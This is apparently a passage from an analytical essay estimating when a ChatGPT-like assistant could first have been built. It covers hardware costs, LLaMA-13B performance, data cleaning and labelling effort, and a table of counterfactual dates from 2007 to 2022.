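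| Basis for the speed | Trillion operations per second, per chip | Days on 1,000 V100s | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent of peak | 37.5 | 24 | $1.7 million |
| Shoeybi and colleagues, 512 V100s | 29.5 | 31 | $2.2 million |
| OpenAI's GPT-3 run | 24.6 | 37 | $2.6 million |

These figures leave out experiments and failed runs. Touvron and colleagues estimate that developing the LLaMA models took 2,048 A100s for about five months, roughly four times the chip-hours of the four final runs. At that ratio, computing for the 2018 project would have cost $7 million to $11 million. A team with full hindsight could have skipped many of the experiments but would still have had to find its own bugs.

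OpenAI could afford this in 2018, because it was already doing a training run of similar size. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, the program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. Its network was an LSTM with 159 million parameters. Training it between June 2018 and April 2019 took 770 petaflop/s-days, or 6.7 × 10²² operations, about 85 percent of LLaMA-13B's total. Those operations accounted for only about 30 percent of the run's cost, and the rest went mainly to playing the games that the program learned from.

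Governments had far more computing power. According to *Deploying Scientific AI Networks at Petaflop Scale on Secure Large Scale HPC* (2020), a 2018 project sustained 999 petaflops while training a network to find extreme weather in climate data. At that rate, training LLaMA-13B would take 22 hours. A language model of this size would have run more slowly because it has to be split among chips, but even at a tenth of that rate, training would have taken only nine days.

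### How good the 2018 model would have been

LLaMA-13B beats GPT-3 on most benchmarks but falls short of GPT-3.5. On exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 46.9 percent, compared with 43.9 percent for GPT-3 and 77.4 percent for code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 generation.

The largest LLaMA, with 65 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, scored 63.4 percent, and 68.9 percent after brief instruction tuning. Training it took seven times as much compute as training the 13-billion-parameter model. On 1,000 V100s running at 30 percent of peak, it would take 169 days and cost about $12 million. Even at that cost, the LLaMA recipe does not quite support Schulman's claim about GPT-3.5. Later recipes might, but developers now often train on text written by stronger models, which a team in 2018 would not have had even if it knew the recipes.

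But a ChatGPT-like system doesn't have to match GPT-3.5. Sam Altman has since called the 2022 version a "bumbling preview", according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). A well-tuned model like LLaMA-13B would probably have been good enough to attract users in 2018, though it would have made more factual mistakes and written worse code than ChatGPT did.

### Software, text and labels

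Training a 13-billion-parameter model takes 208 GB of memory, not counting intermediate results, so each copy needs at least seven 32 GB V100 GPUs. A team that knew Nvidia's 2019 method for splitting a model across GPUs could have written its own version in a few months.

LLaMA's design also includes several changes made to the transformer from 2019 to 2021, such as rotary position signals and a different function inside the small network. These changes are easy to program once someone knows they help. The memory-saving attention code that Meta used came later and would have taken more work. Without it, a 2018 team would have trained its model more slowly.

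Most of the text was available. Two thirds of LLaMA's training data came from five Common Crawl collections dating from 2017 to 2020, and researchers had already built an n-gram model from 975 billion tokens of Common Crawl by 2014. To clean the LLaMA text, Meta removed duplicate lines, discarded non-English pages with a simple classifier, and filtered out poor text with an n-gram model. It used another classifier to keep only pages that resembled the sources cited in Wikipedia. This work didn't require a large neural network, but it did require engineers and a lot of ordinary computing to process several terabytes of text.

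The team could have followed InstructGPT's labelling process, which used about 13,000 written answers and rankings for 33,000 prompts. If each answer took 15 minutes and each ranking 10 (both assumed), the work would have taken 8,750 hours, or about seven weeks for 40 people working 30 hours a week. The team would already have known what to tell the labellers, which would have saved most of the year that OpenAI spent learning it.

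If the team had started in March 2018, when the 32 GB V100 came out, and spent six months on software and text, one or two on training, and three or four on labelling and tuning, it would have finished between January and March 2019. Schulman's date is therefore plausible for a ChatGPT-like system. "A few people" is harder to accept unless it excludes the labellers and funders.

### Taking the hindsight away

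The date moves later as the team loses pieces of this knowledge.

Suppose the lab knows that a large language model will be worth the cost, but not how to divide compute between parameters and text, which DeepMind worked out in 2022. It might then build something like GPT-3, which took four times the compute of LLaMA-13B. Training it on 1,000 V100s would take 148 days at the speed OpenAI reached. Each copy of the model would also have to be split across at least 88 chips instead of seven, which makes the training software harder to write. The assistant would probably be ready in late 2019.

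If the team also doesn't know that such a model will be useful, it has to find out in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-1, GPT-2 and its scaling experiments. GPT-3 then arrives on its actual date, May 2020. Tuning it with a known method might take another six to nine months, so the assistant would be ready around the end of 2020.

A team that didn't already know the recipe would also have had to discover that training on instructions and human comparisons can turn a base model into an assistant. OpenAI presented InstructGPT, which used this method, in January 2022. Collecting dialogue data and building a chat page would have taken a few more months, making spring 2022 the earliest date. Google could have released a similar system at about the same time if it had been less cautious.

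The team would still have had to guess that the public wanted a general chatbot. OpenAI was unsure of this for most of 2022, which explains the remaining delay until ChatGPT's release in November.

How long each step takes depends on the order of the steps. A lab that lacked only the last piece of knowledge could have finished an assistant in early 2019 and then left it unreleased for years.

### Knowledge as the scarce input

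Dynomight's explanation for why nobody trained GPT-2 in 2005 is that nobody knew it would work. Dynomight compares this to the ancient Romans, who had no reason to build ships for the open Atlantic. If they had found a chest labelled as gold from an island out there, they might well have worked out how to build them.

Dynomight also imagines that civilisation collapses and people later rebuild the technology of 2005, remembering only that 10²¹ operations are enough to train a useful text generator. Dynomight thinks they would build one sooner than we did, even though they would have to rediscover the transformer and everything else.

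The United States could plan a huge investment in the moon landing in 1961 because it knew the physics and knew that success would be worth a great deal. By contrast, researchers in 2000 didn't know how to improve language models, what it would cost, how long it would take or how good the result would be.

GPT-3's effect on Google and DeepMind supports this argument. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, give or take a few years (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025)). His dates fit an attempt that began seriously only after GPT-3.

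But knowledge and computing power were less separate than the argument implies, because much of the knowledge came from experiments that needed a lot of computing power. Baidu's 2017 scaling study took about 50 years of GPU time, or 438,000 GPU-hours, compared with 578,000 V100-hours for the 13-billion-parameter model at 30 percent of peak speed. GPT-3, which convinced the rivals, took four times that model's compute. Cheaper chips therefore made the final run affordable and also let researchers find out that it was worth doing. Dynomight partly accepts this, describing a loop in which cheaper computing led to better results, which attracted more people and money.

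All the dates in the table except the last are estimates. Those from the end of 2020 onwards also assume that OpenAI built GPT-3 when it did. Without OpenAI, they would probably be about a year later.

| Date | Sense | System | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2007 | Hardware | Assistant with 1.3 billion parameters | Today's knowledge; BlueGene/L for most of a year at 30 percent of its speed; text from a search company |
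| About 2013 | Hardware | Assistant with 13 billion parameters | Today's knowledge; Sequoia for five months at 30 percent of its speed |
| Early 2019 | Budget | Assistant with 13 billion parameters | Today's knowledge; 1,000 V100s; up to $11 million for computing; a start in March 2018 |
| Late 2019 | Budget, less hindsight | Assistant the size of GPT-3 | No knowledge of compute-optimal training |
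| End of 2020 | Budget, less hindsight | Tuned GPT-3 | Also no advance knowledge that scale would pay; a known recipe for tuning |
| Spring 2022 | Attempt | Tuned GPT-3.5 or a Google equivalent | No hindsight about the technology; a company willing to release a general chatbot |
| 30 November 2022 | Actual release | ChatGPT | None |
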